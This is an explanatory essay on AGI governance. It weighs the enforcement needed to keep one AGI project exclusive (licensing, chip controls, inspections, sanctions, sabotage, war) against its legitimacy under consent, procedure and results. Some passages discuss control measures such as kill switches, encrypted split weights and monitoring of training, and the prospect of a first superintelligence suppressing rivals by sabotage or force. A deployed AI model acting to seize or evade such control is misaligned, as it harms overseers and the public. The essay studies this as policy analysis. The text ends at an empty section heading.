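# The coercion needed to keep a single AGI project exclusive, and what it costs in legitimacy

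## What an exclusive AGI project is, and whom it would have to keep out

An exclusive AGI project is the only effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) permitted within some territory, which may be a country, an alliance or the whole world. Law or force keeps everyone else from attempting it. The project might be a government laboratory, a company with official backing or a consortium of states. People who favour such a monopoly mostly want to end the race between developers, so that whoever builds AGI can slow down. But chips are on sale, much of the research is public, and people who know how to train large models can change employers, so someone would have to keep rivals from appearing. That would require an enforcement apparatus of laws, agencies, sensors, inspectors and perhaps soldiers, which raises questions of legitimacy separate from those about the project itself.

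### The terms

AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Some definitions are stricter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses the term only for systems that do nearly all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Nobody can tell from outside a building whether the people inside are close to either, so enforcers rely on what they can count, which is mostly hardware and arithmetic operations.

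Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Each such process is a training run. Compute is the computing power needed to train and use models, or the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that unsettled stock markets in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

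One Nvidia H100, the chip usually used to measure a facility's size, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a rule against "frontier" training forbids something different each year unless its drafters set a numerical threshold.

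### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, largely have the frontier to themselves. Several other American firms, among them xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also train their own models. The ability is far more dispersed in China, where dozens of companies produce competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company that an enforcer would be unlikely to put near the top of a list of likely rivals, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

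Chinese models are close behind American ones, though the gap depends on the skill. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026. But Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the same model scored 32.2% on a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. So a state that wants a monopoly because it fears cyberattacks has more time than the general rankings suggest.

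A government has less control over models that are already public. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no later law can recall the copies. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. So if a government founded an exclusive project tomorrow, everyone outside it could still run and modify models a few months behind the best closed ones, and the project could deny them only the next generation.

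### Three scopes of exclusivity

The narrowest form of exclusivity covers one country and requires stopping only domestic companies. American officials have used language that hints at this. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a 2025 remark by the energy secretary calling the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither phrase makes clear whether private firms would have to stop, since a government can also race alongside them.

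Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes more explicitly how rival companies might be removed. In one version of his model, a single publicly traded "AGI Corp" leads. The government restricts its competitors' access to advanced chips and agrees not to enforce antitrust law, so that AGI Corp can buy them up. Bostrom takes no side between this version and one with several companies. If AGI Corp were one of today's three leaders, the other two would have to sell, shrink or turn to other work.

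At this scope, foreign states remain free to compete, so a monopoly at home gives the project no more slack than the country's lead abroad. It could even shorten that lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) reaches no conclusion on whether merging the Western projects would make the race with China more or less intense. Pooled chips might speed up the merged project, but China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

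An alliance increases the number of people who must agree to stop. Forethought's 2026 proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of states that set up the first worldwide satellite communications network. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Every member would ban frontier training outside the joint project, so allied states would have to enforce the ban against their own companies and would come under suspicion if they held something back. Non-member countries that stop training frontier models would receive a share of the equity and cheap access to the project's AI, while those that continue would lose all AI-related trade with the members. China may join or comply, but if it does neither, the members would have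 only trade with which to put pressure on a rival state.

A project with worldwide exclusivity would have to keep out every rival in the world, including states with nuclear weapons. Such exclusivity might come about by treaty, or without one if the first project to reach superintelligence became strong enough to stop the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "sabotage, persuasion or force" as the ways it could do so.

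An exclusive project would also have to keep out the next tier of developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These estimates are for a stop to development, but an exclusive project would face the same rivals.

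Small groups matter little at first because they cannot afford the chips, but the number of chips they need falls over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. If that trend held for five years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23, within reach of many more organisations.

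People who leave with knowledge are a problem at every scope. A former employee can carry a training method across a border in memory, where customs checks can't detect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. That is few enough for a government to keep a list of them, which would make enforcement easier but alarm the people on it.

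### Why plans for a halt are a guide

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a general halt, in which no developer builds, because they think nobody, including a joint project, would yet know how to make a superintelligence safe. Their plan is still one of the fullest accounts of what an exclusive project would take. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, locate existing chips, track new ones, forbid some kinds of research and put pressure on states that refuse. Exempting one developer from these restrictions would turn the halt into a worldwide exclusive project. The halt might even end that way, since the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

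The exemption makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. A halt that includes a ban on research slows the growth of dangerous knowledge, whereas an exclusive project keeps producing knowledge that thieves can steal and departing staff can take with them. Rival powers would also be harder to sign up, because they would have to give up something that another developer goes on to acquire, while a halt requires much the same sacrifice from every developer. But a halt may have to last for decades, and exclusivity perhaps only until the project succeeds. The project would also have better AI than anyone else to help with the policing. Plans for a halt therefore probably understate the resistance and leakage that exclusivity would meet, and overstate how long it would have to be enforced.

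### The means of coercion

Enforcers reach for harsher means where milder ones fail. A licence stops a company that obeys the law. It does nothing about a hidden data centre, and a police search does nothing about a data centre in another country. In rough order of severity, the means are these:

1. Licensing: a government forbids training above a certain size without permission, and gives permission to one developer.
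2. Chip control: governments restrict exports, register owners and ban large private clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
3. Secrecy and vetting: the state classifies research, screens the project's staff and limits what they may do after they leave.
4. Searches: police and intelligence agencies look for hidden training through electricity use, supply records, informants and interviews with researchers.
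5. Inspections abroad: these include challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to a site that one state suspects and another has not offered.
6. Sanctions: states cut off trade, finance or visas.
7. Sabotage: a state secretly damages a rival's data centres, chip factories or software.
8. War: a state bombs the facilities, or goes further.

The order is only rough, because broad sanctions on a poor country can hurt more people than a cyberattack that ruins one training run. A project that excludes others also has to reckon with being the target of the last two items on the list. Forethought supposes that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

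### Legitimacy

In its normative sense, legitimacy is the right to rule. In its descriptive sense, which owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, it is people's belief that a ruler has that right. An institution can easily have one without the other. Propaganda can win acceptance for a regime with no right to govern, and a fair court can lose the public's trust. An exclusive project would need descriptive legitimacy for practical reasons, since enforcement is much easier when chip makers report their sales and neighbours admit inspectors than when everyone has to be forced. Whether the project deserved that cooperation is a separate, normative question.

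Philosophers trace the right to rule to several sources. One is consent, since people may be bound by what they agreed to, in person or through representatives. An exclusive project has a weak claim to consent, because, as Bostrom points out, a nationalised American project would leave 95.8% of the world's population without ownership or influence. Another source is fair procedure, which can bind people who never agreed to the outcome, as the losing party in a lawsuit may be obliged to obey the judgment, provided there are known rules, a hearing, an appeal and some way to remove the officials. The last is good results. On Joseph Raz's account, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves.

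A project that shuts out most of humanity without asking them depends heavily on its results for legitimacy. But the searches and closures come first and the results come later, if at all, so the enforcer can offer only a forecast to justify the coercion.

Writers on AI often use the word "legitimacy" without saying which sense or source they mean. Forethought ranks an international project as more legitimate than an American one and less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. Projects rank higher when more states share control, which suggests that the ranking is based mostly on consent. In the same note, Forethought concedes that its short list of founding members is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends the list as perhaps the only feasible one.

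People also disagree about what would count as success. Scher and colleagues judge plans mainly by whether humanity survives. They admit that their proposed halt creates openings for authoritarian abuse, but accept this because they think extinction and the concentration of power they expect from the current race are worse. By the standard of legitimacy, a transition to AGI can fail even if everyone survives, if a few people end up in permanent control and nobody else had a say. The two standards overlap a good deal. Extinction would leave nobody to give consent, and excluded states that see a project as a power grab may steal its weights or neglect safety to catch up, which also endangers survival.

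People who count only survival can disagree with people who also weigh the risk of permanent unaccountable rule when enforcement lowers one risk and raises the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcement lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 7% and raises the chance of such rule from 5% to 15%. The first group approves, but the second approves only if such rule is less than three-tenths as bad as extinction, because its chance rises by ten percentage points while the chance of extinction falls by three.

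## The case that exclusivity is worth the coercion

Most people who favour an exclusive project admit that keeping others out would be unpleasant and risky. They accept this because they expect something worse without it. If any one of many developers could destroy civilisation, they argue, one eventually would, through malice, haste or a mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general version of this argument in a paper that hardly mentions AI.

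### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Almost all the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Suppose that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, a government that learned of this early could close every physics department, but some of the banned physicists would work out why, and some of those would talk. After a few cities had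 been destroyed, the police would be confiscating glass and raiding homes.

His argument runs as follows:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
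2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
3. Halting invention everywhere is unrealistic, and would be a catastrophe in its own right.
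4. Changing people's motives would not help enough, since one person with the means may suffice. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.
5. A general defence therefore requires policing good enough to stop almost anyone, and global governance strong enough to bind states.

He also doubts that governments could wait for proof. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, and the surveillance system he imagines, with cameras and microphones around everyone's neck, would take years to build. But the warning might come only days ahead.

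Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such policing and governance, because he thinks readers already know them, and he doesn't judge whether the protection would justify them. The paper offers a reason for coercion that becomes stronger as the probability of a black ball rises.

### From the urn to AI

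Bostrom applies the idea to AI mainly in a footnote about races to superintelligence. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. Nobody in this scenario wants a catastrophe, so catching terrorists would not prevent one. If the racers are states, better domestic policing would not help much either, and might hurt, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments with firm control over their own citizens. The racers need an authority above them, and Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose its terms would suffice, even if it used illegitimate means.

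The risk depends on the number of developers as well as on the race between them. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *p* of making a fatal error, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be 2% with one project, 9.6% with five and 33% with twenty. Differences of judgement increase the risk further. When many people share a goal but disagree about whether a step is safe, the most optimistic of them can take it for everyone, even if the average laboratory is cautious. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

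This is the best simple argument for having fewer projects, but the numbers depend heavily on its assumptions. Laboratories that use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so a fifth such project adds much less risk than the first. An exclusive project would also run the risk many times, since every new model it trains is another chance of error. And if whoever first built a safe AGI could use it to protect everyone from later dangerous ones, a single failure elsewhere would no longer be fatal.

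Imperfect enforcement could even raise the risk. Suppose the exclusive project has four rivals and the enforcers close three. The last continues in secret, with less care and a 10% chance of a fatal error. The total risk is then 11.8%, higher than when all five projects worked in the open.

### Why not regulate several projects?

Licensing a few careful developers would also reduce the number of draws, so proponents of a single project need a reason to think regulation would fall short. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow. He predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that by 2028 or 2029 AI will be rapidly speeding up its own development. Officials may then have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training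 run just after learning that China has stolen the weights. He thinks this will be "more like fighting a war" than like setting safety standards.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national programme, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

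He wants the security mainly to protect a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while with a two-year lead the United States could use part of it to slow down at a critical moment.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that regulatory schemes that test a model only after training may act too late, because dangerous abilities might emerge during training. They conclude that someone must monitor the training itself, with the power to abort it, and that this requires a single facility. Their consortium of states would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and go further only after proving them safe, so it would move far more slowly than Aschenbrenner's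 project.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which compares four regimes for governing states' military use of AI, makes a more practical argument: a monopoly is easier to verify than a limit. If every state may train AI up to some limit, inspectors have to tell permitted training from forbidden training inside other people's data centres, whereas if only one body may hold the computing power for such training, they need only check that nobody else has it. The paper takes this idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put the world's uranium and thorium under an international authority. It adds that limits could make a race worse by keeping the competitors close together.

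| Regime | Who may build the most advanced AI | What enforcers watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | A few powerful states | Trade in chips and other inputs | The members may go on racing one another |
| Verifiable limits | Nobody above an agreed limit | Training inside every state | Great powers have no clear record of accepting such limits |
| International monopoly | One international body | Who holds the chips | A state could capture the body |
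| Hegemony | Whoever has pulled far ahead | Very little, if rivals cannot catch up | Nobody can guarantee that the winner is benign |

Emery-Xu and colleagues pick no winner. They think it "too soon to tell" whether non-proliferation, verifiable limits or monopoly is the most feasible.

### How the proposals would keep others out

The MAGIC proposal is the most specific. Members of the consortium would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and require cloud companies to block them. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium's scientists would undergo lifestyle monitoring, risk prison for leaks and promise not to do similar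 work after leaving. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a "kill switch", with regular drills, for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency.

GPT-4 exceeded the limit about twentyfold and DeepSeek-R1 about fourfold, so a government that adopted it now would outlaw repeating work that many companies have already done. Cloud companies can enforce the limit on their customers, but not on a firm or state that owns its data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address political feasibility or the laws that a ban would need. They also offer nothing stronger than export controls against a state that refuses to join and already has chips.

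Aschenbrenner is vaguer about enforcement at home. He expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), through something like the defence contracts that tie Boeing to the Pentagon. He doesn't say what would happen to a laboratory that refused. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, though Aschenbrenner thinks it need not involve literal nationalisation.

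Abroad, Aschenbrenner would have the United States and its allies impose non-proliferation on everyone else and use their own superintelligence to shut down rogue superintelligences. He finds an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a state that cheated for a few months might win outright. Others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, are more hopeful about a treaty. Once it was clear that China had lost, Aschenbrenner would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Until then China would still be racing, so his project would not be exclusive during the most dangerous period, when he fears that China might try to sabotage the American effort.

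He has even less to say about controls on the project itself. He asks how the checks and balances would work, says that hardly anyone has tried to find out, and suggests that the Senate confirm the leading officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) has since proposed seven safety features.

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose controlling the supply of chips, and perhaps requiring the major powers to approve each training run with a cryptographic key. They also suggest building the facility somewhere that any major power could bomb. They think a project with a big enough lead might need little enforcement because nobody would bother to compete. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones in late 2026, so no developer has that large a lead. A lead also would not help if much weaker AI could already enable someone to build a biological weapon, and they concede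 that a monopoly would then need global verification as well. They leave open how to persuade an unwilling great power to join.

The precedents are weaker than some of these writers suggest. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. But Bostrom notes that Soviet spies worked inside the project and that the Soviet Union had a bomb four years after the war. Industry also had substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

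It is hard to tell how firmly the proposers still hold these views. A version of Miotti's paper dated 30 September 2025 keeps the whole plan, but it describes the British AI safety summit of 2023 as a coming event, so the new date may be weak evidence of his current view. Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction. Its deadline has not passed, although America's leading laboratories are still separate companies in late 2026. In his 2025 paper on AGI Corp, Bostrom takes no side on exclusivity.

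### The calls to nationalise in 2026

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a different complaint in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that must not stay with "oligarchs". He quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but also reports a suspicion that such forecasts serve to inflate an investment bubble. He says the public cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. His objection to a few owners deciding for everyone holds in either case, and would hold even if AI were perfectly safe.

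R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against all proposals for such control and lists safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth among the usual reasons for them. These reasons call for different policies. A government that wants to share the wealth can tax the companies or buy shares in them. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses "nationalize" for plans under which Washington would take ownership stakes, but part-ownership leaves every company free to carry on.

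Exclusivity is distinct even from full nationalisation. A government could take over every laboratory and keep them competing, or give one private company the only licence. People with democratic motives care about who commands the developers, while people worried about fatal errors also care about how many developers there are. Aschenbrenner appeals to both concerns. He warns that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, but that is a reason to put every laboratory under public control, however many there are.

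### Which steps need exclusivity

If a single error could be fatal, governments have a reason to stop every dangerous project, but they have a reason to stop all projects except one only if they cannot tell which are safe. Miotti would let companies train fairly large models, below the global limit, if they first gave evidence of safety. If developers could give equally good evidence at the frontier, regulators could license all who did so. If nobody could, the exclusive project would be unsafe too, and the sensible policy would be to halt them all. Exclusivity makes most sense between these two cases, when a project could become safe with more time and supervision than it would get under competition.

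A long enough lead would give a project the time it needs without a monopoly. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead and imagines a delay of perhaps six months. Merging the American laboratories would end the pressure they put on one another, but a six-month delay would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead over China. The United States would also have to restrain China or first race further ahead, and racing adds to the danger the lead is meant to reduce. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for giving too little thought to a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. If a pause is feasible, much of his case for a single project fails.

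Bostrom's argument for policing also transfers less easily to AI than his argument about racing. He wants states to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. Training a large model, by contrast, is an ordinary business activity with customers and investors. An enforcer would have to persuade the public that such training is intolerable, or police people who see nothing wrong with it.

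The comparison with nuclear weapons is also open to doubt. According to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, governments control an unusually large part of the nuclear weapons supply chain, whereas most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with some secret knowledge in the last few steps. If AI is more like electricity, a state could guard the military uses and leave the rest of the industry alone. That would be a good response to fears about weapons, but it wouldn't protect against an AI that was dangerous as soon as it was trained.

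Emery-Xu and colleagues' point about inspection holds up best against these objections, because a rule that only one site may have more than a set number of chips is easier to police than a rule about what each site does with them. But a general halt has the same advantage, so anyone who prefers an exclusive project must also believe that somebody has to keep building. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for scientific breakthroughs, such as a cure for cancer, which are valuable but could wait. Aschenbrenner's reason is more urgent, because he believes that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Yet under his plan, China can keep competing until it has lost the race.

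## The case for exclusivity by agreement

An exclusive project would need much less policing if its likely rivals preferred a share in it to a project of their own. The philosopher William MacAskill based his 2026 proposal for Forethought on that hope. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium he modelled it on. The United States would lead the project, its allies would own part of it, and nearly every other country would receive some of the profits in return for staying out of frontier training. The other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, and the United States would control the rest (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

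### How Intelsat for AGI would work

Of the nine founding members, MacAskill chose the five English-speaking countries because they already share secret intelligence, and the other four because their place in the chip supply chain gives them bargaining power. He suggests that America's partners form a bloc before they approach Washington, to get better terms.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages, though only countries could vote. The last 10% would be for countries in good standing, meaning those that obey the limit on training and don't attack the members.

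A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company builds the AI, what constraints it puts on the AI's behaviour, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing and how to enforce the rules. To pass one, the United States would need five of the other founders and nearly 15% of the votes on top of its own. This check would weaken if companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% carried no votes. The United States would then hold 78% of the remaining votes and would need only the agreement of five other founders.

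A government with the data centres on its soil could also ignore a vote. Forethought therefore proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them. *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests a standard cryptographic method called Shamir's secret sharing. The key would be the constant term of a degree-five polynomial with its other coefficients chosen at random, and each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, and therefore the key, but five reveal nothing about the key.

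This protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, and a government that held the building might copy them then. The kill switches would have to cover that case, but MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept them. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, which would leave the American chips running.

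Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times the one in the MAGIC proposal and probably above the largest runs of 2025, so most AI companies could carry on as before. But if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in two years a run at the limit would match one that takes 9 × 10^27 FLOP today. The project could lower the limit to compensate, but more companies would then need its approval.

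To stay ahead, the project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he cares more about the developers' ability to pause at dangerous moments. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

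### MacAskill's doubts, and a smaller monopoly

MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't plan to take the work further. In the newsletter version, Forethought adds that he has become "more hesitant" about whether an international project is desirable. The case for a monopoly depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He now thinks it's more likely that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. He also worries that the project would be bureaucratic, make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and concentrate power.

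US leaders may also be unwilling to make large concessions. They would be most willing if they expected an intelligence explosion, but MacAskill thinks they will more probably see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a smaller monopoly. Only the project could conduct large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build everything else, from cancer screening to forecasting, at any scale. The paper argues that this would be enforceable because few firms can afford such runs. Inspectors could test each model at intervals during training or work inside the company, and people who cheated might go to prison.

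The permitted skills are hard to separate from the forbidden ones. A model that writes good software already has some of the skills needed for AI research, and, as MacAskill admits, someone might add a forbidden skill to a permitted model later. He compares the rule to the law against fraud, which works without an exact definition of fraud. But fraud usually has a victim with a reason to complain, whereas a company that secretly automated its research might harm nobody until it was far ahead.

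### What members would still have to force

At home, the members' ban on frontier training outside the project would mostly affect American firms. One or more of them would win the contract to build the AI, and the others would lose the right to compete at the frontier.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the main penalty abroad would be the loss of AI-related trade, which covers products made by AI as well as AI itself. If AGI came to do most of the world's work, this would be close to a general embargo. Even non-members that complied could not buy chips as good as an H100. A country that kept training would also lose its good standing, and with it the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

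Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to advanced chips the main inducement. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A public-private project led by the United States and its allies would conduct the largest training runs. He thinks chips give more leverage than nuclear materials because many steps in the chip supply chain each depend on one to three companies. But he concedes that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, remove the need for huge data centres. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

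China is the adversary that matters most. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse it a founder's seat, so it could join only by buying shares. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision by itself. If it merely stayed in good standing, then with about 17% of the world's population it would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity for free. Beijing would accept that only if it thought its chances in a race were very poor, or the race itself very dangerous. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, and one of them has already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, so China would also lose less by refusing than most countries would.

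MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make membership easier for Beijing, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it does at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in exchange for chip factories. The project would depend on Taiwanese manufacturers to withhold chips from disobedient countries, but Taiwan would have no founder's vote on which countries counted as disobedient. If China still declined to join, the founders would have offended Taiwan without achieving their purpose.

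Bostrom points out that an Intelsat model would not by itself prevent rival projects, and he considers the chance that the United States and China would both close theirs "quite remote". If they ever became willing, he adds, China might equally stand down in favour of an American company in which it could buy shares. He would let foreign governments and their elites invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, without asking them to stop their own projects, in the hope that they would race less hard. This needs less coercion than MacAskill's plan, but it doesn't produce a monopoly.

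### How Intelsat kept its monopoly

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) begins its history of the original consortium with an American lead. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in the developing world. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states signed interim agreements.

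The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic, and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the US share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5%, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

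Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, removed COMSAT as manager, and set a procedure for separate regional systems, which the interim terms had disallowed. The United States therefore gave up its majority as planned, which is the best evidence that an interim term can work.

But all sides had expected the American lead to shrink, and Washington was willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. If AGI widened the leader's advantage, the United States would have less reason to give anything up five years later, and its partners would have less to bargain with. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, but still prefers to settle the permanent terms later,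 when AGI could help people design better institutions. Until then, the partners would be relying on the kill switches.

Intelsat also never had to stop a capable rival. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional systems followed in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat. Competitors eroded Intelsat's monopoly for decades without causing a disaster, whereas the argument for an AGI monopoly is that one careless rival might cause one.

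### Consent under threat of exclusion

European governments first considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but they realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best deal they could get. Their lack of a good alternative does not make their consent worthless, any more than it does for a patient who agrees to surgery. On an influential account that goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they had a right to expect, and otherwise it is an offer.

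By that test, the reserved 10% of equity is an offer, since nobody was entitled to the project's profits. The promise to respect sovereignty is different because states already owe one another that respect. A project that promised it only to obedient countries would be making them earn something they were already entitled to. Trade is harder to classify. Countries may usually choose their trading partners, but an embargo on a country that has come to depend on AI could ruin it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force, but has no such rule for economic pressure.

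The main reason MacAskill gives for other countries to join is that the United States might otherwise build AGI alone and leave them, at worst, in "total disempowerment". Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on whether the United States has a right to build AGI alone. If it does, offering other countries a share of the votes is generous. But if building it alone would wrong everyone else, the partners are accepting 15% of the votes to avoid being wronged, and their agreement does little to establish the project's right to rule.

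Allies could also threaten Washington. Forethought lists several threats they could make, such as withholding the machines that print advanced chips, or selling them to China. A bargain between parties who can each hurt the other is closer to ordinary consent than one in which the weaker side can only accept. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that nobody can currently replace, would therefore join more freely than New Zealand. Most countries outside the founding group have nothing comparable to withhold.

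### The atomic monopoly that failed

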